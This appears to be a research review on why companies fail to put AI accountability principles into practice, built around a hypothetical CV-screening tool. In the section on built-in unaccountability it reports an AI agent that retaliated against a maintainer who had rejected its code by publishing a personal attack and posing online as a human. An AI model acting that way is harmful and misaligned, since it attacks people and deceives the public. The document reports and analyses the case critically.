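If no forum that can impose consequences takes an interest in the CV tool, a vendor that tests it thoroughly pays for the testing and gains little over a competitor that only publishes a statement of values. The vendor's customers are employers, who may never learn that the tool passed over a good candidate. The candidates would care a great deal, but they don't buy the tool.

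Companies can even benefit from adopting principles without putting them into practice. Mittelstadt observes that a developer gives up nothing by signing a code without enforceable duties, and that its reputation may improve immediately. Signing can also give policymakers a reason not to regulate. Incentives inside companies often discourage putting principles into practice too. One practitioner told MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East that companies reward staff for shipping the model, and an adviser said that companies write principles to match what they already do.

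If commercial pressure were the whole explanation, organisations that exist to do good should follow their principles much more closely. Do-Ngoc and Carmel's interviews offer a partial test, because many of the people they spoke to were strongly committed to helping victims. Some turned their concerns into features. One organisation built a chatbot for people who might be suffering exploitation, on the assumption that an abuser could be watching the screen. The chatbot has no user accounts, collects no IP addresses, resets after two hours of inactivity and has a button for leaving quickly. Another team left photographs out of a screening tool for workers because it judged the risk to workers too high, although frontline staff wanted the photographs.

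Other concerns did not lead to results. One interviewee decided that a tool for assessing forced labour needed long involvement with the people who would use it, but the fellowship funding the work provided neither the money nor the contacts for this, and the prototype remained unfinished. A few people struggled to see a problem. When the researchers asked an investigator whether the indicators in use could lead to profiling by race or nationality, the investigator had nothing to add. Do-Ngoc and Carmel conclude that good intentions are not enough, because people's professions and institutions shape which concerns they recognise and can act on.

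This is hard to explain by profit alone, but it fits the argument about forums better. One interviewee, who advised civil society organisations, remarked that the customer of a non-profit project is the donor, not the beneficiary. Trafficked people may have no more power over a charity's software team than job applicants have over the CV vendor. The study is also small and relies on what people said about their work.

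Some forums for questioning companies already exist. An employer can face a discrimination claim over its hiring, whatever software it uses, and its board can question a manager at any time. But the ranking tool seldom comes up in either. When an outsider does ask about it, a company may produce more paperwork without changing its decisions, which is known as symbolic compliance.

### Work divided among many companies

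Even when a forum asks for an explanation, it may find that no single company knows the whole answer. Nissenbaum's problem of "many hands" mostly concerned people working on one system. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, argue that the problem has since spread across companies. Developers now build products from services that other firms run and control, yet most accountability proposals still focus on a single organisation.

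Their central idea is the accountability horizon, the point in a supply chain beyond which a company cannot see. A company generally knows the firms it deals with directly, and perhaps the firms those deal with, but often nothing further. In the CV case, the horizon might look like this:

| Company | What it knows | What lies beyond its horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Firm that labels training data | The labels its workers applied | What the finished model will help to decide |
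| Model company | How it trained and tested the model | That anyone is using the model to rank CVs |
| Vendor | How its tool instructs the model | What the model learned from, and how many CVs recruiters read |
| Employer | The job, the applicants and its recruiters' habits | Which model the vendor uses and when it changes |

To judge the risk to people with career breaks, somebody needs to know both how the model treats employment gaps and that recruiters never look past the top fifty CVs. The model company could investigate the model but has no reason to consider how recruiters work, while the employer knows its recruiters but can't examine the model. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases no company has enough knowledge of, or control over, both the making and the use of a system to assess its risks reliably. They therefore doubt that risk management is a suitable basis for accountability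 in such chains, which directly challenges the approach taken by NIST, ISO and the EU.

Language models add a further complication because companies steer them with system prompts, which are standing instructions that the model receives along with the user's input. Several companies in a chain can each add their own, and *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each can see only what it wrote. For example, the model company might tell the model to keep its assessments brief, and the vendor might tell it to favour steady careers. Neither instruction looks harmful alone, but together they could lead the model to mark down an applicant for a career gap without considering the reason for it.

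*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why knowledge of a risk may not travel down the supply chain. A supplier may keep the knowledge to itself, most likely for commercial reasons. The supplier may not realise that it has created a risk. Or the risk may come from combining several companies' technologies and appear only once the customer starts using the product.

Ignorance can also be convenient. Cobbe and colleagues describe how large providers, which depend little on any one customer, impose standard contracts that disclaim liability and let them change or withdraw the service. A small CV vendor has too little bargaining power to demand the training data.

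Several measures could help companies see further along the supply chain. Providers could monitor their services for misuse and, as banks must, check who their customers are and what they intend to do. Cobbe and colleagues warn that these customer checks reveal only a step or two more of the chain. Companies could also track data as it passes from one firm to the next. The EU AI Act now requires most suppliers of general-purpose models to give documentation to the companies that build on them, which should help the vendor more than the employer.

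Lawmakers could also assign responsibility without waiting for full transparency. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* suggests dividing it according to what each company contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. According to a commentary on Cobbe and colleagues' paper in Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, the problem of many hands has already prompted arguments for strict liability, under which a company pays for harm whether or not it was at fault. Carmakers are liable for faulty brakes they bought from a supplier, so they inspect their suppliers. An employer that had to pay for every unfair ranking would have a similar reason to question its vendor.

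It is hard to tell how many companies face a serious horizon problem. Cobbe and colleagues reasoned from how AI services work and did not measure how much particular firms know. Three years later, *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) still found relatively little empirical documentation of the relationships between organisations in these chains.

### Is some unaccountability built in?

Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) argue in *No One to Blame* that most researchers treat obstacles to accountability as removable, but that some combinations of people, technology and institutions make accountability unachievable however hard anyone tries. They call this constitutive unaccountability. Their argument starts from Bovens's definition of accountability, which presupposes an actor capable of answering to a forum. Institutions have to give someone that status, much as they make someone a company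 director, and if no available candidate can hold it, the forum has nobody to question.

The study began with a database search for work on AI and unaccountability, which returned 472 publications. Of these, 14 passed an initial screening. After following up citations and reading the candidates in full, the researchers selected 15 papers. They then reanalysed 27 interviews from an earlier project on AI accountability, with 13 technical specialists, seven legal specialists and seven people who work on AI's social side. One researcher coded all the transcripts, and the team discussed the codes. They produced a list of 20 conditions that undermine accountability, each with a diagnostic question, such as whether the person formally responsible has the authority to intervene.

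Finally, they applied the questions to OpenClaw, open-source software for running AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with little human direction. After the maintainer of a popular programming library rejected a code contribution from an OpenClaw agent, the agent published a personal attack on the maintainer in response. The agent presented itself online as a human, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person running it. The researchers detected 17 of their 20 conditions. They acknowledge that choosing such an autonomous system may partly explain the high number.

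The interviews support a more modest claim than impossibility. Just over half of the 248 interview passages the researchers coded concern five familiar problems: unclear or conflicting rules (38 passages), responsibility diluted between companies (24), responsibility diluted within them (23), practitioners who have no contact with the relevant standards (20), and commercial pressure (20). All of these could change. Nguyen and colleagues themselves write that a company may fix internal dilution by allocating responsibility clearly, and that large enough sanctions could counter the profit motive, though companies that benefit from current arrangements would resist.

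Only 33 passages, or 13%, fall under the headings closest to true impossibility, and most of these concern the inability to punish an AI system or hold it morally responsible. These are counts of passages, not people, so a few talkative interviewees could account for many of them. One interviewee compared AI to a dog that bites someone, where the victim sues the owner. The comparison is a good reason to blame the machine's owner instead of the machine. A machine's inability to feel remorse prevents accountability only if the machine itself must answer for what happened, and in the CV case at least three companies could be asked to answer instead.

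The claim is also partly true by definition. Nguyen and colleagues hold that no effort can produce accountability while an arrangement stays as it is, but they accept that people could change most of these arrangements. For example, nobody had to register the OpenClaw agent before deploying it, and a rule requiring registration might have led investigators to its operator within hours.

Their more useful finding may be that an arrangement can block accountability to one forum but not to another. A court can do little when the operator is unknown and the software licence disclaims liability. Trade secrets may stop a journalist, but a regulator with the power to demand documents can get past them, so it might still help an applicant when a newspaper can't.

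### Frameworks that few people test

The 15 papers and the 27 interviews also differed in emphasis. None of the papers mentioned practitioners' lack of contact with existing standards. The papers contained 27 passages about companies portraying AI as inevitable or beyond human control, compared with four in the interviews. If scholars and practitioners worry about different things, scholars may be designing frameworks for problems that practitioners don't recognise.

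*Trustworthy AI in practice* (Baldassarre, Gigante and colleagues, 2024) reports a "plethora" of frameworks and guidelines but little research on whether or how people use them. Accountability ideas may stay conceptual because researchers can publish a new framework much more easily than a test of an old one. Companies would then have many untested proposals and no way to tell which are worth adopting.

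Berman and colleagues examined 37 publications that discuss evaluations of 27 responsible AI tools, including checklists, workshop guides and software for measuring bias. Most evaluations looked at usability, or how easy the tool was to use. Only four publications directly discussed effectiveness, or whether using the tool caused the change its designers wanted. Engineers at the CV vendor might finish a fairness checklist in ten minutes, say they liked it, and release the product unchanged. The vendor could test whether the checklist worked by giving it to a randomly chosen half of its teams and comparing what the two halves released. Such tests are rare. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) found only two controlled experiments in 161 studies.

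The evaluations were also often small and artificial. Researchers recruited participants through their own networks and gave them well-known public datasets, including US census data from 1994. Many designers wanted their tools to fit into engineers' existing routines. Berman and colleagues point out that this may defeat the purpose, since people build such tools because those routines don't produce fair systems.

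To explain this, Berman and colleagues cite an older criticism of user interface research, that researchers run usability experiments, even flawed ones, because they believe they need one to get published. This is consistent with an explanation based on academic rewards, but it is not direct evidence of AI researchers' motives. Access may matter as much as rewards, because outsiders can't run an experiment inside a company without its permission. Companies also share responsibility, since they created 15 of the 27 tools and could have tested those on their own staff. Some may have done so privately, which the review would have missed because it covered only public documents.

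Companies also probably aren't waiting for proof. They run fire drills and financial audits without first asking for a controlled trial, so they would be applying an unusually strict standard if they rejected AI frameworks for lack of evidence.

### The case for ordinary immaturity

All of these explanations attribute the problem to something about AI or the people who work on it. A sceptic could argue that practice has simply not had time to catch up. Companies have learned to manage the risks of medicines, aircraft and loans, and the risk management cycle they use is general enough to cover AI. But NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 date from 2023, and the EU's duties for high-risk systems have not yet begun to apply.

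Deng and colleagues reviewed research on practitioners from 2019 to August 2025. They found that awareness of responsible AI has grown, the work has become more professional and routine, and more companies use toolkits and guidelines. The remaining difficulties, such as too little training and inconsistent support from management, are common in young fields. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East likewise concludes that the main barrier is organisational rather than a lack of commitment or awareness, although it found some companies whose frameworks were only for show.

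The companies it holds up as examples made progress with ordinary management techniques and didn't need a new theory of accountability. A healthcare analytics company added an ethics checklist to its software release process, which teams must complete before a model goes live. The checklist covers validation of the training data, consultation with the people concerned and foreseeable harms. A European insurer estimated what it would cost if the press exposed a biased algorithm, and an executive said the conversation changed once colleagues saw the figures. But these are the companies' own accounts, and they don't establish that anyone was treated more fairly as a result.

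Medicine's history gives this view some support. The American Medical Association's first code, from 1847, dealt only with professional conduct and took a paternalistic view of patients. Detailed duties towards patients and research subjects came much later. But the Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed the atrocities of Nazi doctors, and a US law of 1974 and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. Medicine matured partly because scandals led outsiders to impose rules, which fits the argument about forums better than the argument for patience.

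The accountability horizon may also change little with time. An employer with ten years' experience of AI still can't assess a model that it isn't allowed to examine. Nissenbaum described the problem of many hands in 1996, and it has persisted through several generations of software. More activity is weak evidence of maturity, because a company can hold more training sessions and complete more checklists every year while making the same decisions about what to launch.

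### What each explanation predicts

People can use the immaturity view to excuse almost any failure unless its defenders say what progress should look like. The same is true of rival views, so it helps to state in advance what we would expect to see if each were correct.

| Explanation | Where practice should be strongest | What should narrow the gap | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
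| Abstraction | Fields with shared professional duties | Detailed rules for particular uses | Companies with detailed rules do no better than others |
| Missing measures | Risks that are easy to count, such as system failures | An agreed metric and pass mark | Companies neglect even easily measured harms |
| No forum | Companies that face inspectors, lawsuits or demanding customers | Outsiders who can impose consequences | Companies regularly go beyond documents when nobody asks |
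| Divided work | Companies that build and use their own AI | Information and liability that cross company boundaries | Companies that do everything in-house show the same gap |
| Untested frameworks | Companies that use methods proven in trials | More trials of what works | Companies ignore methods that have passed such trials |
| Immaturity | Companies with long experience of managing risk | Time and practice | Experienced companies add documents each year but decide as before |

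Some findings would fit more than one row. If banks manage AI well, the reason could be their long experience with risk or the supervisors who inspect them. A researcher could separate the two by comparing how carefully a bank manages its lending AI, which supervisors examine closely, and the software it uses to screen its job applicants. Similar care with both would suggest that experience matters more, while care only with lending would suggest that supervision does.

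The postponement of the EU's high-risk duties to December 2027 offers another test. If companies act mainly because a forum demands it, vendors of recruitment tools should now be delaying their bias testing. If they are simply learning, the work should continue at about the same pace. If they lack agreed measures, the date should matter less than the arrival of the European standards meant to supply the detail. The test is imperfect because a vendor may prepare early for a law it expects to face eventually. Researchers would also have to look at which tools vendors delayed, changed or withdrew, and not just count new policies, because a vendor can write a policy without improving its product.

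## What do practitioners say stops them?

Most of the explanations so far come from scholars who look at companies from outside. Researchers have also asked practitioners, the people who build, test, manage, buy or oversee AI systems, what gets in their way. Their answers partly support the scholars, since many practitioners find the guidance vague and doubt that anyone will hold their company to account. But practitioners also complain about more ordinary problems, such as not knowing whose job the work is, not understanding the tools, and having too little time before launch.

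### The Munich workshops

Hohma and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich held two workshops on accountability and risk management and asked participants this question. Both workshops took place before NIST and ISO published their AI frameworks in 2023.

The first workshop had 18 participants, including three organisers. Eight worked in academia and ten in the private sector. Small groups studied hypothetical cases about self-driving cars, robots that help elderly people, and software that assesses borrowers. They listed the risks, suggested what to do about some of them, and said who should do it. They gave the company providing the AI system some responsibility for nearly every risk they examined, and named regulators second most often. Although nearly all the participants had practical experience, they did not discuss who inside the company should act, such as engineers, lawyers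 or product managers.

The second workshop had 16 participants, all from industry, and again three organisers. Hohma and colleagues polled the participants. Thirteen said they perceived AI risks in their everyday work, one said they did not, and two did not vote. Only two used any method or technical tool to deal with those risks, while eleven used none and three did not vote.

Hohma and colleagues take this as a sign that the available methods are not good enough to use. They may be right, but they did not ask people why they used no method. Some may have tried one and disliked it, some may never have heard of any, and some may have thought risk was a colleague's job.

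The participants' comments fit all of these possibilities. Their main complaint was that existing methods do not define who is accountable or who does which tasks. They also mentioned having no process to follow, no plan for correcting problems and too little expertise. Some thought the methods paid too little attention to the people an AI system affects, or could not handle unexpected problems. Opaque models added to the difficulty, because a team that cannot tell why a system behaves badly may not know what to fix. In the discussion, participants added that many companies misjudge how urgent the problem is, and that small ones often cannot afford to develop their own approach.

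When asked what was working, participants named the GDPR, some tools for detecting bias, and fields that people already regard as risky, such as medicine and autonomous driving. The GDPR is a binding law with large fines, so their naming it slightly supports the view that companies act when a regulator can punish them. But participants also liked detailed rules, which the GDPR has, and they may have named it for that reason.

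### What participants wanted from a method

From these complaints, Hohma and colleagues derived five qualities that a method for managing AI risk should have.

| Quality | Meaning | What it might involve for the CV tool |
|---|---|---|
| Balance | A common core for all companies, with additions for particular uses | The usual risk steps, plus a test of how the tool treats career breaks |
| Extendability | Room for new risks, technologies and laws | A new check when the vendor switches to a different model |
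| Representation | Coverage of many kinds of risk, with input from different groups | Returning parents help to choose what the employer tests |
| Transparency | Instructions that experts and non-experts can follow | A recruiter knows whom to tell if a ranking looks wrong |
| Long-term orientation | Monitoring and updates after launch | Someone compares shortlisting rates every month |

Practitioners can find the same framework both too general and too narrow because they want a procedure that they can apply to any system without much thought but that also suits the system they are working on. Participants rejected a single method for everyone and preferred a general model with optional additions for particular settings. NIST's profiles roughly follow this approach.

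None of the five qualities would settle who is responsible. A method can include a space for the risk owner's name, but the company still has to choose someone and give that person authority.

At the end of the second workshop, one group of participants worked on unfair treatment and the other on unanticipated harm to people. Each group designed one process to prevent the harm and another to respond to it afterwards. All four processes had essentially the same steps: analyse the problem, plan a response, carry it out, and test the result. Hohma and colleagues conclude that established ideas about risk management transfer to AI.

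The division of labour was less reassuring. In the preventive processes, management mostly set the goals and strategy, and developers mostly handled implementation and testing. In the processes for responding to harm, the groups spread responsibility across all the teams at every step. That may be realistic, since responding to a serious failure takes many kinds of expertise. But it could also leave nobody at an employer with the authority to switch off the CV tool.

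The exercise is weak evidence that the steps would work in a company, partly because nobody tried the processes on a real system. The organisers had also already presented a risk-based approach to accountability and gave each group a template for mapping out steps and responsibilities, so the familiar result is not very surprising.

The organisers also recruited only a few people, through social media and personal contacts, and these people were probably more interested in AI risk than their colleagues. The organisers did not record the sessions, and they judged a topic's urgency by how often it came up in their notes. Fujitsu funded the work, helped to set its goal and took part in the workshops. The poll therefore cannot show what share of companies lack a method. The complaints are more useful, because later studies with different participants can show whether they recur.

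### "Whose job is this?"

Undefined responsibility was already a familiar complaint before the workshops. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes interviews from late 2019 with 26 people, 21 of them in the US, who worked on responsible AI in some form at 19 organisations. Fourteen worked on the subject alone, and eleven did so as volunteers, outside their official jobs. One interviewee recalled that people who raised the subject faced the question "Whose job is this?"

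Employees who volunteered for responsible AI work had trouble getting credit for it in their performance reviews, and some risked their careers by doing it. In several cases, a company created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in a model that was about to launch. Other employees noticed problems but lacked the standing to do anything about them. A data scientist who volunteered with a responsible AI team saw ethical concerns, but more senior people made the decisions and did not welcome scrutiny.

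This study gives a useful but selective picture of the early days. The researchers recruited participants through their own contacts and then through those participants' recommendations. Everyone they interviewed already cared enough to do the work, so the study leaves out companies where nobody had thought about it.

The complaint was still common years later. For *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 industry professionals in Ireland and the UK. Their employers ranged from a firm with at most 50 staff to one with over 100,000, and all used AI in their core business. Ten of the 15 wanted clearer lines of responsibility, and ten described departments that did not communicate well. Three mentioned AI councils or steering committees formed to bring departments together.

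Some departments wanted another department to take responsibility for their compliance, especially the paperwork. Technical staff tended to talk about weaknesses in the system, while staff in areas such as marketing tended to see accountability as a matter for the supplier or the compliance team. At an employer using a CV tool, recruiters could easily think the compliance team has checked it, while the compliance team thinks the vendor has.

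A company can easily name a manager as responsible for an AI system, but that manager takes on extra work and may be blamed if something goes wrong. Refusing the job is sensible if the company gives no credit for the work and no power to delay a launch. At a conference workshop that Rakova and colleagues ran after their interviews, several groups suggested that people at many levels, from ordinary employees to board members, should be able to veto an AI system, and that nobody should be able to overrule them. That power would give managers more reason to accept responsibility, but a company with so many possible vetoes might struggle to launch even harmless products.

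Practitioners also use "accountability" for more than one problem. Skouloudis and Venkatraman (2025), in *Scratching the Surface of Responsible AI in Financial Services*, interviewed 15 people who worked in European finance. Seven described ensuring accountability in terms such as "tricky", "hardest" or "biggest risk", and five of them raised the subject unprompted. An insurer's chief technology officer asked who would be liable if somebody tampered with a stop sign and caused a self-driving car to crash. That question is about who pays for the damage, so naming a risk owner would not answer it. The insurer can still put someone in charge of checking its own AI before the liability question is settled.

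### Nine barriers in finance

Unclear responsibility was the first of nine barriers that Skouloudis and Venkatraman identified. The others were:

- unintended consequences that companies must deal with quickly;
- difficulty in defining and ensuring fairness;
- business processes that cannot cope with AI;
- conflicts between the aims of different groups;
- the environmental cost of AI;
- people's attitudes, skills and culture;
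- the work of running a system after launch;
- budgets.

Thirteen of the 15 interviewees mentioned problems involving people. A data and sustainability officer at a French insurer thought most staff already knew that responsible AI mattered, and that the difficulty was getting them to care. The head of information security at a Swiss investment bank pointed to a shortage of people who understand both AI and governance. A training course might supply that knowledge but would not necessarily make staff care.

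Several interviewees worried that planning stops once a trial succeeds. After approving an AI tool, a company must still decide who gets a licence, which department pays for it, and what happens when an employee moves to another job. Interviewees put the budget allocation for responsible AI anywhere from 2% to 50%, and few felt confident that their company was spending the right amount.

Skouloudis and Venkatraman conclude that human and operational barriers dominate the challenges practitioners face. Their interviews cannot establish this, because the researchers set out to study non-technical barriers and asked about them specifically, so someone who thought the main obstacle was a lack of good tests would have had less opportunity to say so. The sample was also small, came largely from personal and professional networks, and consisted mostly of men in senior positions. The interviews are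 a good guide to what such people worry about, but they do not show which worry matters most.

### A review of 161 studies

A review by Deng and colleagues of 161 peer-reviewed studies of people doing responsible AI work in industry can show whether these complaints are unusual. They started with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in computer science and other fields, and followed citations until they found nothing new. Two of the researchers annotated the papers, and the whole team helped sort the findings into themes.

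More than 120 of the papers (at least three-quarters) report that practitioners lack expertise or training. More than 120 also report that companies give responsible AI too little priority compared with other AI work. Over 100 (more than 60%) report that the available tools, policies or guidelines are too abstract for the work at hand.

These figures count papers, not companies, so a paper based on a dozen interviews counts as much as a survey of a thousand executives. A passing complaint may also count as much as one that stopped a project. The study by Rakova and colleagues is one of the 161 papers in the review, so its agreement with the review is not independent confirmation.

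The studies also mostly record what people say. Interviews were the most common method, used in 106 papers with an average of 27 participants. Only three papers used contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch and question people as they work, and even fewer used controlled experiments. Practitioners know things about their companies that outsiders cannot see, but they may also prefer explanations that do not reflect badly on themselves, such as having had no time for a bias test rather than having found it boring.

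Most of the participants were Western, though it is unclear how many were American. Deng and colleagues first report that 130 of the 161 papers, or about 80%, included participants from the US, but later put the US share at 38.42% and the UK share at 14.21%. Those percentages equal 73 and 27 out of 190. Since 73 papers had authors at US institutions and about 27 had authors at UK institutions, the later figures may describe where the researchers worked, not where the participants came from. Only nine papers included anyone from Asia, so the obstacles may differ in companies there.

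Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and all nine have written papers that met the review's criteria. Their conclusions are unflattering to technology companies, so they show no obvious sign of protecting Microsoft. A more likely problem is that they recognised familiar themes more readily, since they had helped to establish some of them.

### Using a tool without understanding it

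Practitioners who lack expertise can end up using tools for finding bias in ways that hide it. Software toolkits make it easy to calculate many measures of fairness at once. According to Deng and colleagues, a 2023 study by Balayn and colleagues found that many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding what the metrics meant or whether they suited the case. They then picked some of the metrics and used them to argue that their model was fair.

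The CV tool shows how this could happen, since it narrowly passed the four-fifths rule despite a fifteen-point gap between qualified applicants in the two groups. An engineer who ran every test would see both results and might reasonably take the pass as good news. Someone who understood the metrics would ask which result mattered to a qualified applicant, and would see that passing the rule doesn't make the gap less important.

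Another common mistake is to delete sensitive information. In a 2022 study that the reviewers describe, participants tried to make a model fair by removing or ignoring a person's sex. This often fails because other details can stand in for the missing one. A CV tool that has no data on applicants' sex can still mark a woman down for three years spent looking after children. Deleting the information can also make the problem harder to find, because the employer cannot compare how the tool treats men and women.

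Practitioners can also struggle to explain their work to colleagues in other roles. Data scientists often have no training in explaining a fairness test to managers, while lawyers and designers struggle to turn a policy into instructions for engineers. If an engineer reports an "equal opportunity difference of 0.15", a manager may not realise that, out of every 100 qualified applicants from each group, 15 fewer reach the shortlist in one group than in the other. The company may then make a bad decision even though neither person was careless.

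Practitioners complain of a lack of expertise, and researchers have sometimes watched the resulting mistakes happen. In a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues, data scientists trusted charts they did not fully understand and used them to explain away suspicious behaviour in a model. Interviews may understate the problem, because people who confidently misread a tool would probably not name lack of expertise as an obstacle.

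Training should help with errors like these. It would help less when an engineer already understands two measures and has to choose between them, because that choice depends on what the company owes different applicants.

### When the work competes with the product

Weak company support often means too little time. Teams that test for bias usually have to work within the product team's schedule and budget. Deng and colleagues report that practitioners in studies by Lancaster and colleagues (2024) and Smith and colleagues (2025) said unreasonable time limits restricted them to superficial bias checks, when they could have done deeper analyses with more time. Senior managers often resist responsible AI work when it would cost money or delay a launch.

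Practitioners in several studies feared that shortages of time and staff were turning their work into box-ticking. Such shortages help to explain how a company can have a testing procedure that rarely changes anything. Suppose the CV vendor allows two days for bias testing at the end of a six-month project. The engineer can calculate shortlisting rates in that time, but probably cannot read hundreds of rejected CVs to find out how many came from qualified people. The vendor then records that the test took place and moves on to the launch.

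Start-ups have a harder time than large companies. In a 2021 study by Crockett and colleagues, people at small firms recognised that they should assess bias, but had little room to do so while struggling to survive. Large companies have less of an excuse, although their responsible AI teams may still be understaffed.

Companies also tend to measure success in ways that miss the value of preventing harm. Most of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed found it hard to show the effect of their work. Those in product teams often had to express it through standard business figures, such as clicks, new users or the rate at which customers leave. Stopping a CV-screening tool from unfairly rejecting good candidates may not improve any of these figures, at least in the next quarter.

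Some interviewees argued that fixing a problem is cheaper before launch than after. Others asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out. Both arguments can work, but they protect people best when harm is likely to cost the company money or become public. They are weaker for an applicant who never learns why she was rejected, because her case is unlikely to do either.

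Sometimes a company knows that a model is biased and accepts it. Six of the 15 professionals in the study by McCormack and colleagues reported a conflict between fairness and profit. A senior data analyst said staff in sectors such as finance and insurance give senior leaders options that trade bias against profit, usually by changing which information a model uses. The leaders then choose mainly according to their financial targets. Such a company can already measure bias and act on it, so neither more training nor a clearer framework would change the outcome by itself.

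Rewards can also distort compliance work. Some interviewees said that staff bonuses depended partly on obtaining certificates for their systems, which gave employees a reason to do the bare minimum or even lie. Auditors sometimes discussed problems with the company before writing their official report, and two interviewees said that auditors faced financial pressure to approve their clients. The certificates included the information security standard ISO 27001, so this is not direct evidence about AI certificates. But under ISO/IEC 42001 the company also pays its auditors, and a vendor whose staff earn a bonus for passing might be tempted to describe its CV tool too favorably.

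### Guidance that does not fit the work

A company with enough time and expertise can still not know what a guideline requires it to do on a particular day. Bughin (2024) surveyed more than 1,000 senior executives in the US and Europe. According to Deng and colleagues' summary of the results, organisations struggled to apply guidelines from major technology companies, largely because the guidelines did not correspond to specific stages of AI development.

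An instruction to "ensure fairness" in a hiring model might mean checking who appears in the training data, choosing which details from a CV the model may use, or comparing results after the model is finished. Most existing tools help mainly with comparing results. By then, a vendor may have spent months building the model on past hiring decisions that favoured people without career breaks. A test could still reveal the bias, but rebuilding the model would be expensive, and the launch might be only a week away.

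Different sectors also need different guidance. Lenders have to follow detailed rules on discrimination, but they face limits on collecting and using demographic data. They may therefore lack the data to follow a general guideline on comparing results for different groups. Hospitals have other concerns, such as whether a system that predicts illness follows clinical guidelines.

Over 100 papers report that existing help is too abstract, but only 19 of the 161 reviewed propose something designed for a particular use, sector or stage of development. The review covered only studies involving practitioners, so other such proposals may appear in papers it left out.

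Three of the 15 people whom Skouloudis and Venkatraman interviewed said that their organisations had adopted NIST's framework. The other 12 followed frameworks that their organisations had developed themselves, drawing on sources such as the GDPR and the EU AI Act. In the Munich poll, by contrast, most participants used no method at all. The difference may be because the interviews took place later, because finance is closely regulated, or because only people who played a key role in putting responsible AI into practice were interviewed.

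A tailored framework did not remove every difficulty. An engineer at a Dutch pension fund said developers wanted real data for their AI trials, but a privacy officer refused. The trials went ahead with dummy data and produced very different results, which made them of little use. Everyone had rules to follow, but the framework had not settled what to do when the need for realistic tests conflicted with the need to protect people's data.

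Outside help can be just as hard to arrange. Experts in medicine or other fields are expensive and busy, and the reviewers mention attempts to involve them that failed over scheduling and budget. Privacy rules also made it hard for healthcare developers to share data with doctors. Participants in Munich wanted methods that drew on more people's views, but each additional person needs time, access and often payment.

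### Too fast or too slow

Practitioners disagree about whether companies should worry more about rushing or delaying. Thirteen of the 15 people in the study by McCormack and colleagues described a rush to introduce AI without properly considering or reducing its risks. Some said companies had hastily built models that did not work because the builders had misunderstood the data. In many companies, the data documentation was incomplete or out of date.

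In finance, five interviewees put innovation first and the rest put governance first. A Dutch financial technology company gave all its staff Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, and notified managers when their teams weren't using it enough. A UK financial institution took 12 months to introduce Copilot after deciding to. Another interviewee called approval in eight weeks "lucky and fast", because some trials took half a year to get past the privacy, security, legal and other teams.

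Long reviews may catch problems that quick ones would miss, but they can also lead staff to use AI without their employer's knowledge. The engineer at the Dutch pension fund expected frustrated staff to use unapproved tools, then ask for permission by arguing that they had already invested time and money. For example, a recruiter tired of waiting for an approved CV tool could paste applications into a public chatbot. The employer would have no record of AI being used in hiring, and nobody would be testing the chatbot for bias.

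Suppliers add to the pressure by changing products that a company has already checked. Some finance professionals complained that software providers switched on new AI features by default, and one described a Dutch organisation that blocked Microsoft's generative AI tools while it spent six months assessing them. Ten of the 15 people whom McCormack and colleagues interviewed said they had to take other companies' compliance on blind faith, which is consistent with the idea of an accountability horizon.

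The finance interviews also offer some support for the idea that companies need time to learn. Several interviewees said their organisations had mature controls for older kinds of machine learning, which one stock exchange had used for 10 to 15 years. Their main worry was generative AI, which can produce text, images and other material and is harder to test. If experience solved the earlier problems, it may solve these too, although regulators have watched financial companies throughout and may be partly responsible for the earlier progress.

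The head of AI and data at a trading platform did not expect experience to be enough, and thought responsible generative AI almost impossible because a system that gives different answers to the same question cannot be fully reliable or controlled. That seems too pessimistic, since companies manage plenty of things that vary, including human recruiters, by checking many decisions and setting limits on errors. But the variation does mean that the employer would have to run the same CVs through an AI recruiter repeatedly, see how much the rankings changed, and decide how much variation applicants should have to accept.

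Deng and colleagues likewise report that generative AI has widened the gaps in practitioners' knowledge, partly because it can produce so many different outputs that people struggle to define a fair one. However, most of the studies they reviewed concerned older, predictive systems, and it is unclear how well the findings apply to generative AI. Having too little time or no risk owner would probably hamper work on any kind of AI, but testing a chatbot may require quite different knowledge from testing a system that only sorts applicants into two groups.

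## What does AI risk work look like inside companies?

The studies that record practitioners' complaints also describe who tests models for bias, who explains their outputs, and who keeps records. Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies and compared accounts of this work in earlier papers, mostly from 2019 to 2022, with those in papers from 2023 on. They conclude that work that once depended on volunteers has become an ordinary part of some people's jobs. Like the complaints, these accounts come mostly from interviews.

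### Testing for bias

In the early studies, many participants had never run a fairness test. When tests did happen, the model's builders usually ran them, either because of a public failure or because one colleague kept raising the subject. Some developers discovered biases "by happenstance", and some informal checks began as "water cooler conversations". In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Putting Responsible AI Into Practice*, most of the 24 practitioners interviewed similarly called their company's approach mostly reactive, partly because they had no metrics to show whether a model was behaving responsibly.

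Existing law made less difference than one might expect. Finance, healthcare and human resources all have privacy or discrimination rules, but studies of these fields found that organisations often formally required fairness testing and rarely gave anyone the support or expertise to do it. For example, an employer might require a bias test of its CV tool but employ no one who could run it.

From 2023 on, more practitioners describe testing as routine. The fairness specialists whom Smith and colleagues interviewed for a 2025 study had often set up pipelines that put models through a fixed series of checks. Voria and colleagues (2024) found that testing had become a habit for some developers, especially where the employer helped them learn the software. Much of that software, such as Microsoft's Fairlearn, IBM's AIF360 and Google's What-If Tool, is free and comes from large technology companies.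 Few practitioners knew these toolkits before 2022, but in recent studies practitioners use them to audit products. User experience (UX) researchers, who study how people use a product, now also contribute examples of harm they hear about from users.

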